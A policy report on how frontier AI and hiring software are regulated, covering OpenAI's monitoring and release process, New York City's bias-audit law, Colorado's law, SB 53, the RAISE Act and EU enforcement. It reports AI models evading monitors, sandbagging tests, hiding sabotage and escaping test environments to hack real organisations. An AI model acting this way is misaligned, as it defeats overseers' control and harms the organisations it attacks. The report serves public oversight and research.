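OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly in tests undetected, and could sometimes hide sabotage. Overall, OpenAI saw fewer violations of security rules than with GPT-5.6 Sol. But the monitors are one of the safeguards that justified the release, and they have become less reliable as the models have become more dangerous.

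Critical is also the framework's top level, so OpenAI has no higher threshold for identifying a later model that is much more dangerous than Astra. The rewrite should probably add one. It is unclear how many people are working on such questions. According to a Financial Times report covered in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

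### Tests and internal use before release

Holding back a model protects the public only if the company can control it in the meantime. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) describes how models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic reached the computer systems of real organisations in 2026. Tests for dangerous abilities therefore need safeguards in place before anyone knows how dangerous the model is. The AI Security Institute, which runs such tests, also announced changes to its security in October.

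Companies also use new models internally, often long before release. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the system card, Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the announcement, from 24 February. The company published its new policy that same day. A model in internal use may write code, run experiments and reach systems that hold the company's secrets. A rule that applies only at release cannot prevent the model from misbehaving or being stolen before then.

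Executive Order 14409 sets no limit on what a developer does with a model before officials receive it. If the order had applied to Mythos Preview and the government had used all 30 days, officials would have received the model on 8 March, 12 days after Anthropic's staff began using it. A developer could choose to show officials a model sooner.

OpenAI now requires a new model to pass a test of its behaviour before staff may use it. Other models monitor all training and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Before August, this monitoring covered only the work OpenAI considered riskiest. The company aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of spotting something worrying. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alarms is false, they are expected to stop the work. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power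 as the work it covers.

An hour should be quick enough to interrupt many attacks, since the fastest break-in on Zero Energy took more than five hours. But the alarm helps only if the monitors notice the behaviour, and Astra can sometimes evade them.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a process in which a model starts in an isolated environment, moves to internal use and only then reaches customers. This resembles California's permits for driverless cars, except that OpenAI decides for itself when a model is ready for the next stage. A regulator could require companies to report when they begin internal use of a model above a certain level of ability. That would cost little and would not require the regulator to judge the model.

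### Compulsory licensing or voluntary testing

Under a licensing system, a developer could not release a covered model until a public authority had approved it. The main reason to want one is that voluntary testing is only as good as the least careful company's testing. Anthropic and OpenAI both took costly precautions in 2026, but another developer could skip them and release a similar model, putting the careful companies at a disadvantage. Anthropic gave this reason for dropping its promise to pause. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation. A licence requirement would apply the same delay to every developer of a covered model.

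The other strong argument is that recall and liability, the usual remedies after harm, would work badly here. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, and the losses from a major cyberattack could be far greater than its developer could pay.

Opponents of licensing can answer that governments are not yet good at testing models. The US benchmarks are secret, so outsiders cannot check whether they measure the right thing. A slow licensing office would delay defenders' access to the best tools, while attackers could use models downloaded from countries without a licensing law. A test that takes a year to design may also be useless by the time it is ready, because models are quickly getting better at hacking. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI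 cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

Officials could also use a licence to favour some companies or punish others. The American request to keep models from British testers, later withdrawn, shows how quickly access to a model can become a foreign policy issue. And China's system shows that a compulsory test can have strict rules on political speech but no pass mark for hacking.

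Voluntary testing has produced results. The British government had no power to demand access to Mythos Preview and Astra, but it still found out what they could do. NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major models before and after release. Voluntary arrangements now also include the White House accord of September 2026 and assessors who work inside the companies. But companies agree to tests partly because they expect something worse if they refuse, and that pressure may not last. The NIST agreements also left out other frontier developers and did not require anyone to publish the results.

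Proposals in the US Congress would go further. The Congressional Research Service mentions a bill that would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment, and a draft that includes security testing of frontier models. The Trump administration has repeatedly rejected binding safety rules, but even it said in October that developers must report security incidents.

A law could make testing compulsory without introducing licences. Developers whose models exceed a set level of ability would have to give an independent assessor access to them for a fixed period before extensive internal use and again before release, and the assessor would publish a summary. Companies could no longer refuse to take part, and officials and customers would get a warning. Nobody would have to act on it, so a government that wanted to be able to stop a release would still need a separate emergency power,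 with published grounds and a quick appeal.

Compulsory testing seems easier to justify for now than a general licence, because a licence needs a pass mark. A regulator would have to say how often Astra's safeguards may fail before the model becomes too dangerous to sell, and neither OpenAI's framework nor the executive order gives a number. The exception is a very capable model that the developer wants to make available for download. Since attackers could remove its safeguards, the regulator could judge it by its test results without them. Such a model should probably not get a licence if it breaks into a well-protected network in 12 out of 12 attempts.

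## New York City's hiring law: compulsory audits that few employers published

Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, employers that use certain software to choose among applicants must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year and must post a summary of the results online. It was the first law anywhere to require such audits of commercial hiring tools. The law does not set a passing score. Researchers who looked for the audits a few months after enforcement began found very few.

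### What the law requires

The city council passed the law in late 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces it, wrote the detailed rules. The rules apply to hiring and promotion for jobs in the city, including remote jobs attached to a New York office.

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the DCWP takes this phrase to mean that an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

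An employer that uses a covered tool must have had it audited within the past year and must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell applicants that software will evaluate them and which qualities the software assesses. Applicants may ask for a human alternative, but the employer can refuse unless another law requires one, as may happen when an applicant is disabled.

Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Fines for a single violation could reach $547,500 a year, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). The paper also notes that the law does not specify whether to count violations by tool, by applicant or by job advertisement. All these duties fall on the employer, because the city has little power over software companies based elsewhere. But the software company usually has the data the auditor needs.

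### How to calculate an impact ratio

The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. Suppose 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women advance to the next round. The selection rates are 40% and 28%, and the impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one:

28% ÷ 40% = 0.70

If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women. The law does not require a comparison by age or disability.

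US employment regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.80 suggests discrimination and warrants a closer look. In the example, 32 women would have had to advance to reach 0.80. New York City's law requires the employer to publish the 0.70 ratio but lets it keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

The ratio also doesn't account for group size. Even if a tool treated men and women equally, selection rates as far apart as 40% and 28% would appear by chance about 7% of the time with 100 people in each group, and almost never with 1,000. If a fair tool selects 40% of all applicants, a group of 20 has a 25% chance of a ratio below 0.80. The DCWP therefore lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that a fifth of the ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those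 for Indigenous applicants, so the audits provide the least information about some of the groups most exposed to discrimination.

### A search of 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search employers' websites as a job applicant might, for up to 30 minutes each. Across 391 employers, the students found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices to applicants (3%). Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

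In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) found 19 audits in a separate search. Software vendors, which the law does not cover, had posted five of them.

These numbers do not mean that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer without an audit on its website may:

- use no such tool
- not know about the law
- have decided that its tool is not covered
- still be looking for an auditor
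- have an audit that it is keeping to itself
- have sent its notices by email or post
- have put the documents where the students could not find them

Some of these are violations and others are legal, and an outsider cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that complied but not those that broke the law. Most of the sample also came from a list of companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so the figures may not hold for warehouses or restaurants.

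None of the audits that did exist explained the results well enough for an applicant to decide whether to apply. The law does not even require an audit report to explain that a lower ratio means a larger gap between groups.

### How an employer can put itself outside the law

Of the 26 employers that answered questions from Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may well have been right, because whether the law applies depends on both what a tool does and how an employer uses it.

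Suppose an employer ranks applicants by a software score, their experience and an interview:

| | Software score | Experience | Interview | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 40% | 30% | 30% | Yes, because the score has the most weight |
| Second version | One third | One third | One third | No, because no criterion outweighs the others |

Both versions use the same software on the same applicants, and a low score can still lead to a rejection in the second. Applicants cannot see the weights. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls the employer's discretion "unfettered", and the law gives applicants no formal way to challenge the employer's decision. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, a tool's tier depends mainly on its intended purpose, so changing the weights would not change the tier.

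The narrow definition resulted partly from lobbying. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts, some of whom said software vendors and large employers had pushed to weaken it. Civil society groups had warned the city that the words "substantially assist" would let employers exempt themselves.

The exemption has some merit, because an employer that gives the software less influence to avoid the audit may make its hiring less dependent on a biased tool. But applicants gain nothing if the employer changes only its description of the process.

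### Why publication can discourage honest tests

An employer that posts a ratio of 0.70 gives rejected applicants and federal regulators evidence for a lawsuit, but if it posts nothing, it risks a fine from the city. The law gives employers no protection for publishing their results, so a cautious lawyer might advise an employer to keep a bad audit private or never to commission one.

The published results are consistent with this. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.80. Yet auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then did not post it. At least one employer had removed an audit with two low ratios from its website, though it may have stopped using the tool.

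Auditors have a reason to describe biased software as common, because they sell a solution to it. The two figures also measure different things, since an audit contains about 30 ratios and a tool breaks the rule if any one of them is low. Still, the public audits probably make hiring software look fairer than it is.

An employer can also improve the result before the audit is finished. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that it would be easy to pick rows of a client's data that gave "stellar results", although the auditor would not do so. Another auditor's client had no gender data and assumed that half its applicants were women. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules let the auditor decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The employer chooses and pays the auditor.

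Employers had little reason to fear that the city would find a violation, which was probably a bigger problem than the size of the fine. In theory, the city could fine an employer more for one violation that lasted a year than the $365,000 a company paid in 2023 in the first federal settlement over biased hiring software.

### The State Comptroller's audit of enforcement

The DCWP relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, so an applicant had to suspect that software was involved, know about the law and report the employer. In June 2025 the department's head told the city council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints. She also said that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the city had given it no new resources to enforce the law when it passed (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

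In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, gave part of the explanation in a review of the first two years of enforcement. Auditors called the city's 311 information line with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

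The Comptroller's staff also rechecked 32 companies that the DCWP had reviewed. The DCWP had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones, for example with the auditor's independence or the data. All 32 companies had published audits, so they were probably among the more cooperative employers, and the comparison doesn't cover those that published none.

In its reply, the DCWP said there was no evidence of widespread violations. This is a weak defence, because most of the test complaints never reached the agency. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better training and technical help from the city's technology office. But it declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations on its own, or to investigate fully the potential violations the auditors had found.

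It is unclear how far the DCWP may act without a complaint. The Comptroller's office concluded that the law allows the department to do so, while Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no such investigative powers. The council could settle this with a short amendment.

The department has since become more ambitious. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. The department focused early on decisions made by algorithms, and the law firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. More staff should make it easier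 to spot flawed audits on employers' websites, but investigators would have to ask for records to find an employer that never posted an audit.

### Scope, a public register and inspections

Wright and colleagues would first change the definition to cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, whatever the employer says it does with the result. The law would then apply to many more employers, including small ones for which a yearly audit is a real expense. The rules already let employers that use the same product pool their data, which could reduce the cost.

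Both research teams also want a central register of audits, so that nobody has to search hundreds of websites. A standard format would make the results easy to compare from year to year. But a register would not show which employers had failed to file. The city could address that by requiring every employer above a certain size to declare whether it uses scoring software. Failing to declare would then be a violation in itself, and an employer would take a greater risk by falsely denying that it uses the software than by interpreting "substantially assist" in its own favour.

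Inspections would not depend on applicants noticing anything. If each year the DCWP examined how 100 randomly chosen employers hire, it could also estimate how many employers overall break the law, which nobody knows now.

A pass mark is harder to get right. Wright and colleagues suggest a minimum ratio, even an arbitrary one, since a law that accepts any result gives employers little reason to fix a bad tool. But a minimum would give employers another reason to hide a bad result, and a fair tool could fail by chance when a group is small. The minimum would probably work only alongside inspections and a test for statistical significance. The council might also give an employer that reports a low ratio time to fix the tool before any fine.

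### Colorado's law on consequential decisions

In 2024 Colorado passed a broader law that would have required companies to prevent discrimination as well as disclose information. It covered AI that was a substantial factor in a "consequential decision", such as one about a job, a loan, housing, insurance or medical care. The state replaced it before it took effect.

| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
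|---|---|---|
| Covered systems | AI that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in it | Technology that "materially influences" such a decision |
| Duties before use | Reasonable care against discrimination, a risk management programme and yearly impact assessments | Notice to the people affected |
| Rights afterwards | Correction and appeal | An explanation within 30 days of a bad outcome, correction and, in some cases, human review |
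| Start date | February 2026, later June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the first law when he signed it and asked legislators to revise it. They could not agree on revisions in 2025 and only postponed the law from February to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department challenged the law, and a federal court suspended its enforcement in April 2026 (Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026)). Polis signed the replacement on 14 May.

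ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* says that only the state's attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, companies get 60 days to correct a violation unless it was deliberate or repeated.

The new law should help individual applicants more than New York City's does, because those who are rejected will learn what part the software played and can correct wrong data. But it no longer requires companies to assess the effects of their systems every year. One applicant's explanation cannot show that a tool rejects women more often than men, because that requires data on many applicants.

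Colorado has the same problem with scope as New York, because a company may decide that its tool does not "materially influence" anything. Sun Media's *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (2026) reports that the attorney general's office asked in August for views on a low and a high threshold. The office's October draft includes a presumption of material influence, which could make it harder for companies to exempt themselves. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants this presumption narrowed and the start delayed until at least a year after the final rules appear (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked for stronger rules.

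The attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. As of 20 November, the law was still due to start on 1 January, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

### Whether hiring became fairer

Neither of the two studies of Local Law 144 shows that hiring became fairer. Wright and colleagues argue that the law's design makes it impossible to tell whether it did, because the published audits are few and probably unrepresentative. The Comptroller examined enforcement rather than hiring decisions. Colorado's law has not yet applied to anyone.

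The evidence that the law changed behaviour is modest. Some auditors told Groves and colleagues that it had made clients discuss and document their software for the first time. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York City but kept it elsewhere. That removes the software's bias from its New York hiring, but the recruiters who replaced the software may be more or less biased, and nobody has to audit them.

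That employer could provide some of the missing evidence by comparing how often women and minority applicants advance for similar jobs inside and outside the city, before and after it dropped the tools. Researchers could run a broader test by sending employers in New York City and nearby parts of New Jersey pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. To show that the law had changed anything, they would also need comparable results from before July 2023.

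## California, New York and the EU: disclosure duties for frontier developers

California, New York State and the EU all require frontier developers to explain in writing how they handle the worst risks of their models. California chose this approach after its governor rejected a stricter one. Its law has applied since January 2026, and New York State's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from August 2026. These laws cover only a small number of companies, so officials at least know which ones to check. New York City could not tell which employers had broken its hiring law, partly because so many might be using hiring software.

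### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill covering models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care that it did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. From 2026 an independent auditor would have checked their compliance every year.

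Among AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun opposed it. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and that this could create a false sense of security about smaller models.

A group of experts then wrote a report for the state that strongly emphasized transparency and reporting. Wiener built the report's findings into his next bill, SB 53, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, and says Newsom called it a blueprint for other states.

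SB 53 left out SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, shutdown requirement and yearly audits. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, although Newsom had criticised that bill for selecting models by size. SB 53 requires a developer to publish how it decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but does not prohibit the release of a dangerous one.

### The three sets of rules compared

The table draws on the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The information on EU fines comes from Wilson Sonsini (2026). The RAISE Act is New York's law, and the Code of Practice is a detailed guide to complying with the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models.

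| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 training operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25 for the strictest duties, or by decision of the Commission |
| Companies with the full duties | Yearly revenue over $500 million | Yearly revenue over $500 million | Any revenue |
| Safety framework | Public | Public | To the regulator, with a public summary if needed |
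| Report on each new model | Public, no later than release | Public, no later than release | To the regulator before release |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Depends on the harm, for example 2 days for critical infrastructure |
| Whistle-blowers | Protection for staff who handle the most serious risks | No clause | Protection under the Code, and an official reporting tool |
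| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

New York's legislature had also passed a stricter bill that banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. She said the original bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). It drops the ban and cuts the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original ones.

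The amended law still goes further than California's in some respects. Large developers must file an ownership statement every two years and pay for a new oversight office within the state's financial regulator. That office can add reporting requirements by regulation, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions, which the legislature would then have to pass. The shorter deadline will also matter outside New York. A company that discovers a critical incident on 1 March has until 16 March to tell California but only until 4 March to tell New York, so it will have to be ready for the earlier date.

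The EU rules provide mainly for disclosure to a regulator. Companies that sign the Code of Practice give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of completing it. They also promise to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable under criteria they have set in advance, and to give independent evaluators free access, including to versions with few safeguards. The Code is voluntary, and a company may show in another way that it complies with the Act. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the first signatories, but Meta declined to sign.

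### Holding a company to its own framework

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework that covers ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous abilities, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its models internally. If the developer breaks its own framework, California's attorney general can sue it.

Suppose a company writes in its framework that an outside laboratory will check whether each new model could help with biological weapons before the model is released. If the company skips the test, it breaks the law, even if the model is harmless. A competitor that wrote only that it "consults outside experts where appropriate" could legally skip the same test. Companies therefore risk penalties more for precise promises than for vague ones. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within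 30 days.

Compliance with SB 53 can depend on how a developer's own framework is worded, as a dispute in February 2026 showed. OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High for hacking ability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting harmfully on its own, and that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without them. OpenAI said it had complied because the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, but it conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

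Companies can also keep their most demanding promises out of the legally binding document. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Two months later, it dropped its promise to pause, which was in the voluntary policy.

The fines are small for the companies concerned. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million. A Californian judgment could still be expensive if customers lost trust in the company or if people suing it used the judgment as evidence. A start-up with revenue of $100 million must also report critical incidents, but SB 53's section on civil penalties names only large developers, so it sets no fine if the start-up fails to report.

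### What a computing threshold measures

Developers can estimate a model's training computation with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text a model learns from. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. A model with 400 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens would need:

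6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

This model would exceed the threshold in Article 51 of the EU's AI Act but fall well below the one in California and New York.

A company can calculate this measure before training begins. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would be closer to what people worry about, but nobody would know whether the law applied until someone had built and tested the model.

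The drawback of a compute threshold is that a capable model can fall below it. DeepSeek-V3, the base for DeepSeek's R1, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same formula, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. R1 needed some further training, but that would have had to triple the total to reach even the EU threshold. Yet the Carnegie Endowment credited R1 with placing Chinese AI at the global frontier.

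Several techniques can widen this gap. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large "teacher" model, giving the small model abilities that took a lot of computation to create. California's definition counts any later fine-tuning of the same model but does not mention the computation that went into a separate teacher. A model can also become more capable after release by working longer on each question, which adds nothing to its training total. As computing gets cheaper, some fairly ordinary models will also cross the threshold.

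The EU partly solves this by letting the Commission place a model under the strictest duties on other grounds, such as its number of users. Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a panel advising the Commission can trigger this process with an alert backed by only a simple majority. This seems better than a fixed number alone, because officials can respond to a dangerous small model without waiting for a new law. The revenue threshold in California and New York leaves another gap, since a start-up could raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it had much revenue.

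Outsiders may also find it hard to tell which models are above the threshold, because SB 53 does not require developers to publish how much computing power they used. In the EU, this figure is part of the documentation that the AI Office can request.

### Which incidents companies must report

California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Companies must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

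- unauthorised access to a model's weights (its trained parameters) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

These definitions are so narrow that a developer might not have to report a terrorist using its model's advice to make a weapon that killed 40 people. OpenAI may not have had to report the best-known incident of 2026 either, in which its models, while being tested, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so only the fourth category could apply, and it is debatable whether breaking out of a test environment counts as deceiving the developer.

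The public cannot find out how companies have interpreted the definitions so far. Incident reports in California go to the Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. The office must produce yearly summaries without company names, starting in 2027, and New York's first summary is due a year later. Until California's first summary, outsiders cannot tell how many reports the state has received, if any.

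EU officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their test incidents before these became public, according to Euronext. The companies did so just before the Commission could impose fines, so they may have acted partly because enforcement was close. They also had good reason to report the incidents anyway, since the organisations their models had attacked might have told the authorities first.

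### The AI Office's first investigations

Before August 2026, the AI Office depended largely on cooperation. The Commission welcomed OpenAI's offer of access to a model for cybersecurity work, but had no enforceable right to such access (The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*). Since 2 August, the Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order companies to reduce risks. Refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine (Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how companies must give access to their models and how they can defend themselves before the Commission fines them.

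The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of the most powerful models received additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By 1 September the Commission had written to more than 30 companies (The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026)). The subjects of its questions included security and copyright (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

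OpenAI and Anthropic then received requests about the test incidents. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Voluntary disclosure was therefore inadequate even from two companies that publish more about safety than the law requires.

In November the Commission asked for more information about how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their practices in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers a Bloomberg report that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations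 of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission itself said only that it was assessing the replies.

Any case will have to deal with the AI Act's exemption for research activities. Some lawyers argue that it covers the incidents because both happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption makes sense for an experiment that stays in the laboratory, but it is harder to defend once a model has attacked another company. It would also be odd if the EU's strictest duties did not cover the stage at which developers find out what their models can do.

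The AI Office may also lack the staff to check what it receives. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, and Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding another 38. Uuk describes an open letter, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, in which three civil society groups warn that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to verify such claims, for example about computing use and test results.

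### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere, measures how much AI developers tell the public. The 2025 edition, published that December, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, with one point for each indicator satisfied. The indicators covered how each company had built its main model, what the model could do, and what happened after release.

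| Edition | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 |
| 2024 | 58 |
| 2025 | 40 |

IBM received 95 points in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney received 14 each. Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people used their models and were affected by them.

The researchers had introduced harder indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the 18-point fall does not mean that every company had become more secretive. The 2025 results are still a useful baseline, because the researchers published them just before SB 53 took effect. Improvements in later editions might be partly due to the new laws, but much of what the index measures is outside SB 53, which does not require companies to publish anything about their training data.

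The index also counts facts without showing whether they give an accurate picture of the risk. A company could satisfy every indicator on safety testing with tests that miss the main danger.

### What METR found behind a public report

Anthropic claimed in its risk report that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. On 20 October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of this claim, a rare outside check on a company's published account.

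METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. Its main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and it gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to make the models behave well. A conclusion that depends on limited abilities may not hold for the next model. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

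METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This is one report by one company. Companies can have good reasons to withhold such examples, since they might teach an attacker how to avoid detection. Anthropic also let METR see them and publish its criticism, which many companies would not do. But if selective publication gave a misleading impression even here, readers should be cautious about reports that no outsider has checked against the full evidence.

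SB 53 provides only a partial remedy. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. It also allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer that redacts information must describe what kind it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. The state can therefore request the full version if it investigates, but the public cannot tell whether the redacted text would have been reassuring.

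### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have since given some outsiders more regular access. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto publication. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and request delays.

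Unlike the public, these assessors can compare what a company publishes with what its staff know. But a delay can make their reports less useful. If an assessor finds a serious problem in a model a week before release and the report appears two months later, the report can help future users but cannot influence the release.

Anthropic compared its assessors to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison holds for access but not for authority. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its practices, while METR can only publish its findings, and Anthropic can end the arrangement.

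The White House accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump, may extend outside checks to more companies. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. An early start could help the auditors learn how each company works. But as with New York City's bias audits, a company that chooses its own auditor has a reason to pick an undemanding one, and clear standards would make that harder.

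### Whether disclosure changes what developers do

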